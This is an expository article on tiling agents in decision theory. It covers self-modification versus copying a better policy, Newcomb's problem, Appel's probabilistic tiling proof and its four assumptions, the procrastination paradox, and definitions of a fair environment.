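# Self-modification by imitation and tiling in reflective decision agents

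## Tiling, self-modification and the option of copying

In decision theory, a property of an agent *tiles* if an agent with that property does not prefer to change the property in whatever makes its later choices. Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* likens agents that build successors much like themselves to tiles repeating across a plane. Much of the interest is in agents that choose by expected utility, the standard account of rational choice. Such an agent may come across a rule of behaviour that does better than its own way of choosing. It can rewrite itself to follow the rule, or it can work out what the rule prescribes next and do that without changing how it chooses. If copying the rule in this way is always possible and never has a disadvantage, the agent has no reason to rewrite itself, and choosing by expected utility tiles. The arguments for that conclusion are mostly proof sketches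 and forum posts, and they depend on assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Policies, procedures and successors

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every observation. A *decision procedure* is the method by which an agent arrives at its actions. Suppose a commuter looks at the sky each morning, estimates how long her bicycle and the train would each take, and chooses the faster. If she therefore cycles when it is dry and takes the train when it rains, that rule is her policy, and estimating and comparing is her procedure. A neighbour who cycles on exactly the same days out of habit, without comparing anything, has the same policy but a different procedure.

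The standard way to compare options under uncertainty is by expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the ride takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 50 minutes, in a headwind, with probability 0.2, the commuter expects it to take 26 minutes. She cycles if the train takes 30. An agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility by its own estimates is a *maximiser*. Those estimates can be wrong, so a maximiser who misjudges headwinds can do worse than a neighbour who follows a good habit.

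Suppose the neighbour does arrive earlier on most days. The commuter could give him her bicycle key and rail pass and let him hand one back each morning. This is *self-modification*, an action that changes how the agent will choose later, and it makes the neighbour her *successor*. An artificial agent's successor is the program that makes its next choice, which may be the same program as before or a new one. Likewise, if the commuter keeps her key and pass, her successor on Tuesday is herself on Tuesday. She could also benefit from the neighbour by *copying* him. She knows that he goes by the wind forecast, so she can check the forecast, work out that he would take the train, and take the train. She then travels the way he would have chosen for her, but she still makes the choice herself.

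*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) formalises these notions using a set O of possible observations and a set A of actions. A policy is a function π: O → A that assigns each observation an action available there. Anything the agent remembers counts as part of the observation, so a policy can respond to the past. An observation paired with the agent's response, (o, a), is a *policy-point*, and a policy is the set of its policy-points. Some actions in A are self-modifying, and each of these forces certain policy-points into the policy. The authors acknowledge that this is a simplification. A real program would change its behaviour by editing its source code. The formalism also cannot represent a modification that inspects the current policy and alters it depending on what is there.

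Textbook models of choice tend to leave out self-modification. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the omission with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a controller. His mind is outside the game, and he can treat himself as an indivisible thing that never changes. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same material, so she can alter her own workings. She has difficulty knowing whether an alteration is an improvement. If she builds a successor more intelligent than herself, she has full power over what to build but very little power over the result, because the successor will outthink her.

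### Trust between moments of an agent

An agent that considers whether to alter its successor is in effect considering whether to trust it. To make this precise, Demski and colleagues define an *agent-moment* as the agent at the time of a single decision, and an *agent-over-time* as a collection of agent-moments that count as one individual. One agent-moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. This trust is always relative to a range of possible modifications. For example, on Sunday evening the commuter may trust her Monday self to choose the route, and so decline the neighbour's services, but still put the alarm clock out of reach of the bed. A set of properties tiles across an agent-over-time if its earlier moments trust its later ones with respect to modifications that could violate those properties.

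The definition does not require the agent to prefer staying as it is. An agent that rates a modification exactly as highly as no change still trusts its successor, and it might choose between the two at random. A tiling theorem therefore shows that the agent has no motive to change itself, but it does not guarantee that the agent will stay the same.

A property also seldom tiles by itself. If the argument that a maximiser stays a maximiser assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs about its own future choices, that accuracy must also last, or the argument covers only the first step. For this reason, Demski and colleagues prefer to examine the whole abstract description of an agent's design. They also allow the trusting party and the trusted one to be different individuals, such as a person and a machine, and they see this as the theory's use for AI safety. Their agents reason with probabilities,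 whereas earlier work studied agents that act on what they can prove. That work encountered what markov and Bagiński, in *Tiling Agents*, call the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far such an agent can establish trust in its successors by proof.

### Newcomb's problem

A decision theory applies to every choice, including the choice of a decision procedure, a point that Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. So one can use a theory to choose which theory to follow from tomorrow on. If the answer is a different theory, anyone who follows the first one today will abandon it to prevent choices that it would rank highest when the time came. Soares and Fallenstein, using older terms, call such a theory "unstable under reflection" or "not self-recommending". Demski and colleagues call it "in some sense inconsistent". The qualification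 is fair, because the two pieces of advice concern different acts at different times and so don't logically contradict each other. Also, a rich eccentric could make any theory look bad in this way by paying people to give up whatever theory they held.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put the million in the closed box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), she has been right 99% of the time in the past, and dollars directly represent utility.

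| | She expected one box | She expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theorists rate an act by its effects, while evidential decision theorists rate it by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it.

Evidential and causal decision theorists choose differently when faced with the boxes. For the evidential decision theorist, the closed box is 99% likely to be full if she takes it alone, which gives an expected $990,000. Taking both gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so she takes one box. The causal decision theorist reasons that the closed box is already full or empty and that her choice can't change it. If q is her probability that it is full, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 to her and two boxes are worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is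 worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so she takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so she usually gets $1,000.

Suppose that, on the evening before the prediction, the causal decision theorist is offered a device that will make her take one box. The predictor will very probably notice the device and expect her to take one box, so by her own reckoning installing it raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that she would "leap at" such a commitment. They contrast this with a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. There she would turn down a device that stopped her from smoking, because the lesion, unlike the predictor, does not respond to what she is going to do, so the device would not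 improve her chances of survival.

The offer to self-modify also has to come early enough. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that follows causal decision theory and is about to face an exact duplicate of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Before the duplication, the program will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the duplicate will inherit the change and each of them will get 2 instead of 1. After the duplication, it declines the same rewrite, even though its preferences haven't changed. It now treats the duplicate as a separate player whose behaviour it cannot affect, so it calculates that it gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the duplicate does.

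Soares and Fallenstein argue that a program of this kind would only partly repair itself, even if it had the chance early on. The rewritten program would do well in problems that begin after the rewrite, but as badly as ever in problems that began before it. A blackmailer who had the program's original source code, and could predict from it whether the program would pay, could still extract money. They find a similar instability in evidential decision theory, although agents that use it do collect the million in Newcomb's problem.

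According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of causal decision theory can agree that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. They assess preparing and choosing as separate acts. This is a coherent defence of taking both boxes, but it concedes that causal decision theory does not tile, because a causal decision theorist who could prepare by rewriting herself would do so and would then no longer be a causal decision theorist.

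Copying would not have spared her the rewrite. The one-boxing policy is about as easy to compute as any policy, and in front of the boxes she is free to make its move. She does not want to, because by her reckoning at that moment the move costs her $1,000. She foresaw this refusal the evening before, which is why the device was worth so much to her then. An agent that can compute a better policy's moves may therefore still want to adopt the policy. To lose that wish, it must also expect its later self to value those moves as it does now.

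### Beliefs about unfinished computations

An agent that weighs up its own later choices needs beliefs about what a program will output before the program has finished running, which ordinary probability theory does not allow for. Whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 follows from arithmetic alone, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the answer as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, however little it has calculated. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this demand with a weaker one. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders, which are themselves programs, buy and sell at these prices and profit from mistakes. If the price of some statement swung up and down forever, for example,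 a trader could keep buying low and selling high. A *logical inductor* is a computable process whose prices no efficient trader can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) argues that the prices must come to reflect any mathematical pattern an efficient program can detect, because otherwise some trader could exploit the pattern. Where there is no quick method of prediction, as seems to be the case for distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. The statements may concern the inductor's own prices, and a logical inductor learns to trust its future prices above its present ones, which makes it attractive for work on tiling. However, these properties hold only in the limit, or asymptotically with poor bounds on the speed of convergence, and Garrabrant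 and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical.

In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a forum post under the name Diffractor, Alex Appel (2018) sketched a proof that a maximiser tiles under certain conditions, some of which a logical inductor meets in the limit. Appel warned that the proof might have serious problems. The idea behind it is that an agent doesn't need to adopt a better policy if it can take the same actions itself. The commuter, for example, doesn't need her neighbour's judgement to get to work earlier, because it could only help by leading her to take the bicycle or the train, and she can take either without him.

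## Why an agent that can copy a move need not adopt the policy behind it

Taking the bicycle or the train is a single choice. An agent that keeps making choices indefinitely gives up more when it hands them over to another program, because that program can also pick its own successor. The proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* covers this more general case and concludes that, under four assumptions, a maximiser never rates becoming another program above staying a maximiser. Under the same assumptions, a maximiser that also breaks ties in favour of staying one remains a maximiser forever.

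### Choosing an action and a successor

In Appel's setting, a program runs at each turn. It takes no input and outputs an action and the program that will run at the next turn. Each program therefore determines an infinite sequence of actions, starting with its own and then its successor's. A utility function assigns every such sequence a number between 0 and 1.

The maximiser has a list of programs that it could turn into, and it can combine any action with any program on the list. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility. Let U(x, B) be the utility that results if the agent takes action x at turn 1 and program B runs from turn 2, and let E₁ be the agent's expectation at turn 1. The maximiser then picks the pair (x, B) with the highest value of

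E₁[U(x, B) given x]

where "given x" means "supposing that the agent takes x". Because it rates an action by what it would expect on learning that it had taken it, this agent is an evidential decision theorist. The supposition mentions the action and leaves out the successor. "I take x" is a more probable event than "I take x and become B", and estimates of what follows from an event tend to be more reliable when the event is more probable.

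For a similar reason, the agent looks only one step ahead and does not evaluate long plans as a whole. With two equally likely actions at each turn, any particular 20-move plan has a probability of about one in a million, so the agent would have very little basis for estimating its consequences. If some program carries out a good plan, the agent can still follow it by copying the program's move at each turn.

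An agent that stays a maximiser names a program M as its successor. At turn 2, M also chooses by maximising, using the expectation E₂, which reflects whatever the agent has observed or calculated in the meantime.

### A route with two moves

Suppose the commuter's neighbour gets to work in two moves, cycling to the river and then crossing by the bridge. The commuter knows this route and values the trip at 10. On 30% of mornings a ferry is waiting at the river, and taking it would make the trip worth 12, but the neighbour ignores it. (Dividing all the values by a constant would bring them between 0 and 1 without affecting any choice.)

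If the commuter lets him decide for her from the start, the trip is worth 10. Alternatively, she can copy his first move and make up her own mind at the river. She then takes the ferry if it is there and copies his second move if it isn't, and the trip has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6.

The additional 0.6 comes entirely from the mornings when she leaves his route. On the other mornings she makes the same moves as he does and gets the same 10. Appel counts this freedom to change course as an advantage of copying one move at a time, since the agent may later find a better sequence of actions.

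The freedom is valuable only if she expects to use it well. Suppose she believes this morning that she will be too optimistic about the ferry when she reaches the river, and that taking it would really make the trip worth 7. Deciding for herself is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, and she should let the neighbour decide. A general argument for staying a maximiser must therefore assume something about how far the agent trusts its later judgement, as well as that it can copy.

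### The four assumptions

Suppose that at turn 2 the rival program B outputs the pair (b, B′) and M outputs (m, M′). U(x, b, B′) is the utility of taking action x, then b, and then the actions that B′ and its successors output.

The assumption that *abstract equals concrete expected utility* is

E₂[U(x, M)] = E₂[U(x, m, M′) given m].

On the left, the agent considers its choice as "I take whatever I choose", and on the right it considers the particular action m that it is going to take. If the commuter is about to take the ferry, she must value "I choose a way across" as much as "I take the ferry". Appel thinks that a logical inductor probably meets this condition. If shares in the two descriptions had different prices, a trader could buy the cheaper share, sell the more expensive one, and profit when both turned out to be worth the same after the agent acted. An agent that follows causal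 decision theory can violate the condition.

The assumption of a *fair environment* is

E₂[U(x, b, B′)] = E₂[U(x, b, B′) given b].

The right-hand side also includes the information that the maximiser itself takes b. This information must not change how good the sequence of actions looks. For instance, the commuter must not expect a worse crossing by the bridge merely because her own comparison of the options led her to it. A predictor that penalised whatever maximisers choose would violate the condition.

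*Copying* requires that if B is on the agent's list at turn 1, then by the time M chooses at turn 2, it has computed B's output (b, B′) and has B′ on its own list, so that it can pick that pair. To ensure this, Appel divides each turn into two phases. In the first, the agent establishes its own previous action and runs every program from the previous list to see which pair it outputs. It then adds the successors that these programs name to the current list and works through the tiling proof. It picks a pair only in the second phase. The agent does not have to know at turn 1 what B will do at turn 2. Similarly, the commuter can leave home without knowing how her neighbour would cross the river, as long as she can work it out when she gets there.

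Appel calls copying *strategy stealing*, a term from game theory. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) attributes to Nash an argument that the second player in the board game Hex cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then use that strategy to win. The comparison is loose, because Appel's agent has to work out an actual move and make it, while the theft in Hex is hypothetical. According to *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019), proofs of this kind seem to show that a winning first move exists without identifying one.

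This makes the copying condition hard to satisfy, because the maximiser needs enough computing power to run all its rivals. Appel concedes that a solution in which one program is clearly more powerful than the rest is not fully satisfactory. In the discussion below the post, Appel explains that the list can grow but contains only programs that are guaranteed to halt in a reasonable time. A critic replies that all of these programs might be far from optimal. The proof would still be valid, but staying a maximiser could then be at least as good as becoming any program on the list and still be far from optimal.

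*Conditional future-trust*, finally, connects the two turns:

E₁[E₂[U] given x] = E₁[U given x].

Supposing that the agent takes x, its present estimate of a utility must equal the estimate it now expects to have at turn 2. The commuter who expected to be too optimistic about the ferry violates this condition. Appel acknowledges that equations of this form fail for many suppositions, but found them plausible when the agent is certain to learn by turn 2 whether the supposition is true. Taking x meets this requirement, because the agent will know by then whether it did so. Later, in the discussion, Appel expressed less confidence in the general condition.

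### The proof

Suppose that at turn 1 some pair (x, B) has a strictly higher expected utility than every pair that has M as its successor, including (x, M). The action is the same in (x, B) and (x, M), so the agent must expect B to do better than M from turn 2 onwards, but the proof shows that it cannot expect this.

The agent supposes it has taken x and considers how it will view its situation at turn 2. The table starts with the value of having stayed a maximiser and ends with the value of having become B.

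| Estimate at turn 2 | Compared with the line above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E₂[U(x, M)] | | |
| E₂[U(x, m, M′) given m] | equal | Abstract equals concrete expected utility |
| E₂[U(x, b, B′) given b] | equal or lower | M picks the best pair it has, and by the copying assumption (b, B′) is one of them |
| E₂[U(x, b, B′)] | equal | Fair environment |
| E₂[U(x, B)] | equal | By the copying assumption, M has computed that B outputs (b, B′) |

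So at turn 2, having stayed a maximiser is worth at least as much as having become B. The agent can establish this at turn 1, before it knows what either program will do. It therefore expects, given x, that the difference E₂[U(x, M)] − E₂[U(x, B)] will be zero or more. Conditional future-trust allows it to replace each of these later estimates with its present one:

E₁[U(x, M) given x] ≥ E₁[U(x, B) given x].

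This contradicts the assumption that (x, B) was strictly better than (x, M), which completes the proof. Turns 1 and 2 can be any two consecutive turns, with the actions before them held fixed.

In the table for the two-move route, the commuter gets 12 instead of 10 by deciding for herself at the river if the ferry is there, and 10 either way if it isn't. She doesn't know at home whether the ferry will be there, but deciding at the river is at least as good in both cases, so it is also at least as good when judged from home.

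She can predict what her neighbour would do by working through his rule, but to predict her own later choice that way she would have to finish making it. The copying assumption therefore applies only to programs other than the maximiser. For her own later choice, she relies on knowing that it will be the best one by estimates she trusts. The equality of abstract and concrete expected utility seems unusually important to Appel because, combined with future-trust, it lets an agent rely on its future self without knowing what that self will do.

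The four assumptions are not quite enough. When the agent has proved that a quantity is at least c if it takes x, its estimate of that quantity given x must also be at least c. Its expectation of a difference must equal the difference between its expectations, including conditional ones. The step from the first line of the table to the second also replaces an abstract successor with a concrete one, whereas Appel states the equality only for actions and extends it to successors during the proof. M must also actually pick the best pair, and an agent that sometimes acts at random to learn about its options does not always do so.

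### Breaking ties

The contradiction rules out a program that is strictly better than M, but not one that is equally good. Such ties are likely to be common. If the commuter already knows there will be no ferry, deciding at the river and leaving the decision to her neighbour are both worth 10 to her. Whenever an agent expects to copy a rival's every move, keeping its own program and switching to the rival's program both lead to the same actions, so in a fair environment they have the same value.

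A maximiser that broke such a tie at random might become B. The argument would then no longer apply, because B names its successor by its own method and may never return to maximising. Appel therefore puts M first in the agent's tie-breaking order. If the assumptions hold at every turn, a maximiser at turn 1 is then followed by maximisers at every later turn. Appel's definition has the maximiser calculate expected utility as if maximisers had taken all the earlier actions, and this result makes that assumption true.

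The rule is an added assumption that expected utility maximisation does not require. Following it does not lower expected utility by the agent's own estimates, since it applies only between options that the agent rates equally. Demski and colleagues (2025) proved their theorems for updateless agents without such a rule, and concluded only that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself.

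### Postponing the change forever

The pair (b, B′) that M can copy at turn 2 includes B's choice of successor as well as its action. Making the move b leaves the agent a maximiser, but naming B′ as its successor is still a self-modification, just one turn later. The proof comparing M with B relies only on M having this option, so applying it once shows that the agent loses nothing by postponing the change to turn 2. Similarly, the commuter could decide for herself to cycle to the river and hand the decision to her neighbour there instead of at home.

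At turn 2 the agent can apply the proof again, with B′ as the rival, and conclude that it loses nothing by waiting until turn 3. Since this works at every turn, the agent never has a reason to change at any particular turn, though it is less clear that it loses nothing by *never* changing.

If there is a last turn, the conclusion does follow. At that turn, the agent's choice of successor no longer matters, so M can take any action a rival would take and do at least as well. Staying a maximiser is therefore also at least as good at the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to turn 1. Without a last turn, this backward argument has no starting point. According to Appel, earlier work on agents that reason by proof had made reasonable progress where the chain of agents building further agents is finite. The post claims tiling for an infinite chain.

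Even then, an agent that copied every action of B would be safe, because it would produce the same infinite sequence of actions and, in a fair environment, get the same utility. The difficulty arises when the agent is free to do something else. Suppose an agent should press a button once, as late as possible. Pressing it at turn k is worth 1 − 1/2ᵏ, and never pressing it is worth 0. A rival program presses the button at turn 5 and gets 31/32. The maximiser copies it for four turns. At turn 5 it compares pressing now, for 31/32, with pressing at turn 6, for 63/64, and so it waits. The same reasoning makes it wait at turn 6 and at every later turn, so it never presses the button and gets 0. It could have prevented this at any turn by becoming a program that presses the button at the next one, but the tiling argument implies that it had no reason to, because a maximiser could press the button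 at the next turn too. The freedom to depart from the other policy, which gained the commuter 0.6, loses this agent the 31/32 it would have got by copying the rival throughout.

The four assumptions do not clearly exclude this outcome. The copying assumption concerns what the agent can compute, and each of the other three requires some of the agent's estimates to agree with others. None requires the agent's expectations about the whole infinite future to be true. An agent could satisfy all the equations while being confident at every turn that it would press the button at some much later turn, and be wrong every time. Problems of this type are called the procrastination paradox. Appel was unsure how the maximiser in the post would behave in them and left the matter for further analysis.

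The paradox arose in work on agents that reason by proof. In a simple version, there is one agent for each turn, and all of them want the button pressed eventually. Each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later one will. If every agent can prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, each leaves the button to the others, and nobody presses it. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a related theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of theories that extend Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, the theories can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain additional numbers beyond all the ordinary ones. One might say that the agents are right about the button only if it can be pressed on a turn that comes after every ordinarily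 numbered turn.

Reasoning with probabilities does not by itself remove the problem. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise it may do as it likes. Suppose the probability that agent 7 or a later one presses the button were below 1. The probability for the agents after agent 7 would then also be below 1, so agent 7 would have to press, which would make the original probability 1. The same contradiction arises for every agent, so the oracle must give probability 1 that the button will be pressed, however many turns have passed. But then no agent has to press it, and all of them can consistently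 be certain that it will be pressed while none of them ever does so. These agents, unlike Appel's, follow causal decision theory, so the result doesn't settle how Appel's maximiser would behave.

Not everyone considers this a serious defect. One participant in the discussion of the oracle version thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite problems, because so many ways of reasoning get them wrong and they seem so unlikely to arise. Another view in that discussion was that people see immediately that someone has to press the button, so a theory that fails to show this lacks some part of good reasoning. The second view has more force for the tiling argument than it might elsewhere, because Appel's conclusion is itself about an infinite future and an infinite counterexample is therefore a fair test of it.

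A possible remedy, which the post on reflective oracles attributes to Fallenstein, is to require utility to be a continuous function of the actions, meaning that sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference. If nothing after turn N can change the utility by more than some amount δ, the agent can treat turn N as the last and work backwards. It then loses at most δ by never changing, and δ shrinks towards zero as N grows. This would exclude the button problem, in which pressing the button still makes a difference of nearly 1 after a thousand turns of waiting. Appel's post does not state such a condition, and it may be undesirable as a general requirement. One question raised in the discussion of the oracle version is whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted long enough before dying out could be almost as good as one that existed indefinitely. Someone who thinks it could not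 has a utility function that is not continuous in this sense, and the proof does not show whether an agent with those values can safely postpone the change forever.

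## What a fair environment has to mean

Appel's proof that a maximiser tiles assumes that the environment is fair. Every tiling theorem seems to need some such assumption because, as Demski and colleagues point out, an environment could otherwise punish tiling. Suppose the commuter's employer fined her every morning she compared the bicycle with the train, whichever she then took. She would do better to give the neighbour her key and pass, even if she could work out all his choices and copy them. The assumption has to exclude employers like this one. Ideally it would still allow Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor also responds to facts about the agent.

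### Choices and rituals of cognition

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky suggested that a fair environment rewards people for what they choose, not for following a particular method of choosing, which he calls a "ritual of cognition". His example of an unfair environment is a being that rewards people for listing their options in English and taking the last one in alphabetical order, but gives nothing to anyone who makes the same choice for another reason. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, fills the closed box for anyone she expects to take only that box, whatever their reasons. Demski and colleagues apply the same idea to machines. They consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ rather than Python.

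Yudkowsky concluded that a rational agent should never envy someone else merely for their choice. His advice, "Just do the act you envy," is also the idea behind copying. He was answering the philosopher James Joyce's defence of two-boxing, in which Rachel takes the extra thousand and misses the million, while Irene refuses the thousand and becomes rich. Rachel admits that she would like to be Irene's type of person, but says that what she envies is Irene's options, because the million was never there for Rachel to take. Yudkowsky replied that Irene had better options only because of what she was going to choose, and that Rachel could have chosen the same.

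We could define a fair problem as one that is *action-determined*, meaning that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. This definition is too weak.

### The Evil problem

In *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), the forum user drnickbone exposed the weakness. TDT is timeless decision theory, which represents an agent as a computation that may be correlated with other computations, such as a predictor's simulation of it. Yudkowsky writes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In drnickbone's variant, a highly accurate predictor called Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the boxes and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent takes only that box. A real TDT agent knows that its choice will match the simulation, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the simulated agent took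 one box, take both, and get $1,001,000. The payoff depends only on which boxes an agent takes, yet TDT agents do worse than all others. drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent that expected such problems would want to turn itself into a causal decision theorist, even though TDT was meant to make such changes unnecessary.

Appel discusses a starker version, the Evil problem, in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018). An agent may take one of two boxes, a plain one or a shiny one that is itself worth $10. Omega predicts which box the maximiser will take and puts $1,000 in the other. If Omega expects the maximiser to take the shiny box, any agent that takes the plain one gets $1,000.

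An evidential maximiser expects Omega to have foreseen its choice. It expects nothing if it takes the plain box and $10 if it takes the shiny box, so it takes the shiny box. Agents with other decision procedures can collect $1,000 from the plain box.

A maximiser can also treat the environment as a function of its action. It then works out what each box would pay while holding Omega's prediction fixed. Suppose this agent faces the problem many times and takes the shiny box with probability p, in a pattern that it can't predict itself. Omega puts the money in the plain box whenever the agent is going to take the shiny one, so the agent values the boxes as follows:

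- plain box: 1000p
- shiny box: 10 + 1000(1 − p)

If p is low, the shiny box looks better and the agent takes it more often. If p is high, the plain box looks better and the agent takes the shiny one less often. Its behaviour settles where the two values are equal:

1000p = 10 + 1000(1 − p), so p = 0.505.

Each box then looks worth $505. But Omega is always right, so the agent never finds the $1,000. It gets only the $10 for choosing the shiny box, which it does in 50.5% of rounds, for an average of $5.05. (Appel prints 502.5 and 5.025, which are inconsistent with a $10 box. They correspond to p = 0.5025, at which the shiny box would still look $5 better than the plain one.) Experience does not correct the agent's estimates, because after every round it can verify that the other box contained the $1,000.

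A program that always took the plain box would earn $505 per round, a hundred times as much, provided that Omega kept predicting the maximiser. The maximiser can easily compute the program's choice and make the same one, but whenever it does, the money is in the shiny box. Copying therefore fails, and the agent has a strong incentive to rewrite itself. Rachel's defence, which was doubtful in Newcomb's problem, is correct here. The program does have better options than the maximiser, because the maximiser would not get the program's payoff by making the program's choice.

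An agent with a source of randomness that Omega could not predict would find the money about half the time. Another of drnickbone's problems shows that randomness is not a general remedy. Omega calculates which of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie, and puts $1,000,000 there. The best the TDT agent can do is pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of finding the money. Any other agent can work out that the boxes tie and take box 1. Adding more boxes can make the TDT agent's chance arbitrarily small.

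Some participants in the discussion of drnickbone's post thought that these problems discriminated against the TDT agent, because every other agent knows that it is not the one in the simulation. One of them imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment in their source code. If Omega announces that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is a different program and safely take both boxes. But Alice would still do worse than her rivals, and Omega could simulate Bob next time. Another participant worried that programs that cared so much about a comment would also fail to cooperate with near-copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma.

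### Regret-free environments

Appel considered a stricter definition, under which an environment is *regret-free* if the maximiser never expects that it would have done better by optimising for some other environment. The Evil problem fails this test. A maximiser that wrongly believed the plain box always pays would take it every time. It would earn $505 per round, because Omega would still be predicting the maximiser without that false belief. For any fixed strategy, some imaginable environment rewards exactly that strategy, and a maximiser optimising for that environment would follow it. In a regret-free environment, the maximiser therefore expects to do at least as well as any fixed strategy available to it.

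The definition permits a version of the Evil problem in which Omega predicts whoever is choosing. Nobody then gets the $1,000, whatever their decision theory, and a maximiser that takes the shiny box does as well as anyone can. Pruss (2025) describes a more realistic problem of this type, in which the predictor only has to do better than chance and neither box has any value in itself. Once people have chosen a box, they think the money is more likely to be in the other one, so they have reason to regret their choice. Appel's definition excludes a different kind of regret. In Pruss's problem, if the predictor is right about everybody 60% of the time, everybody expects $400, and no delusion or change of decision procedure would help.

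Appel's own objection is that the definition protects only maximisers. An environment could count as fair even if Omega simulated some other decision theory and systematically underpaid its followers. One could instead define regret separately for each agent, but then ordinary games could count as unfair to simple agents. For example, a game with the money in the right-hand box could count as unfair to a program that always takes the left-hand one. Regret-freedom also assumes much of what a tiling theorem should establish, because a maximiser that already expects to do as well as every fixed strategy has no incentive to become one.

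### When choosing an action is bad news

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* sets a more specific condition, that learning the maximiser chose an action must not lower the action's expected payoff. The Evil problem violates this condition by a wide margin. The evidential maximiser is almost certain that it will take the shiny box and that the $1,000 is therefore in the plain one. It expects the plain box to yield nearly $1,000 if another program takes it, but nothing if the maximiser takes it. If the maximiser can choose a successor before the boxes arrive, and Omega will still base its prediction on the maximiser, it gains about $990 by choosing a program that takes the plain box.

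Appel states the condition as an equation, but the proof uses it in only one direction. If supposing that the maximiser had chosen an action made that action look better, copying would become more attractive, and the agent would have even less reason to rewrite itself.

The agent that treats the environment as a function also violates Appel's assumption that abstract and concrete expected utility are equal. It values each particular box at $505, but if it knows its own record, it values "I take whatever I choose" at only $5.05. Appel later explained that the assumption was meant to rule out such cases. The evidential maximiser satisfies the assumption, because it values both "I take whatever I choose" and "I take the shiny box" at $10. The proof therefore also needs the fairness condition.

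One reader thought fairness did not need a separate assumption, because Appel had already defined utility as a function of the sequence of actions. Appel replied that the environment might contain a built-in predictor of the maximiser. Payoffs would still depend on actions in a fixed way, but learning the maximiser's choice would also give information about what the predictor had done. The reader accepted this and restated the condition as a requirement that, for any given sequence of actions, the payoff be uncorrelated with certain facts about what particular programs output.

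### Choosing now and choosing later

Correlation is also central to a later disagreement about updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks the response that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, so its stability was only a conjecture. A critic replied with a counterexample. Demski answered that tiling arguments always depend on assumptions, so one should ask when a theory tiles rather than whether it does. He thought that excluding the counterexample would require assuming that a later action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it.

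The prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. Suppose an agent will play tomorrow against a program that reasons just as the agent will then, so each expects the other to make the same choice. Mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 1, so the agent will cooperate tomorrow, and today it foresees that both will. If it thinks its decision to rewrite itself today reveals nothing about the other program, it expects forcing itself to defect to yield 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and it has a motive to do so. If it instead expects the other program to make the same decision about rewriting, it expects forcing itself to defect to yield only 1, and it leaves itself alone. The agent considers the same rewrite in both cases, so the motive comes from a difference between what today's decision and tomorrow's decision reveal about the opponent.

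Demski regards this as a difference in ritual of cognition, since deciding early and deciding late can produce the same policy. The critic agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but considered it a big one and did not want to make it for practical purposes. As an example, the critic compared a human deciding whether to program an early AI system to take some action with the superintelligence that grows out of that system deciding, a thousand years later, whether to take it. The human's decision would presumably correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences.

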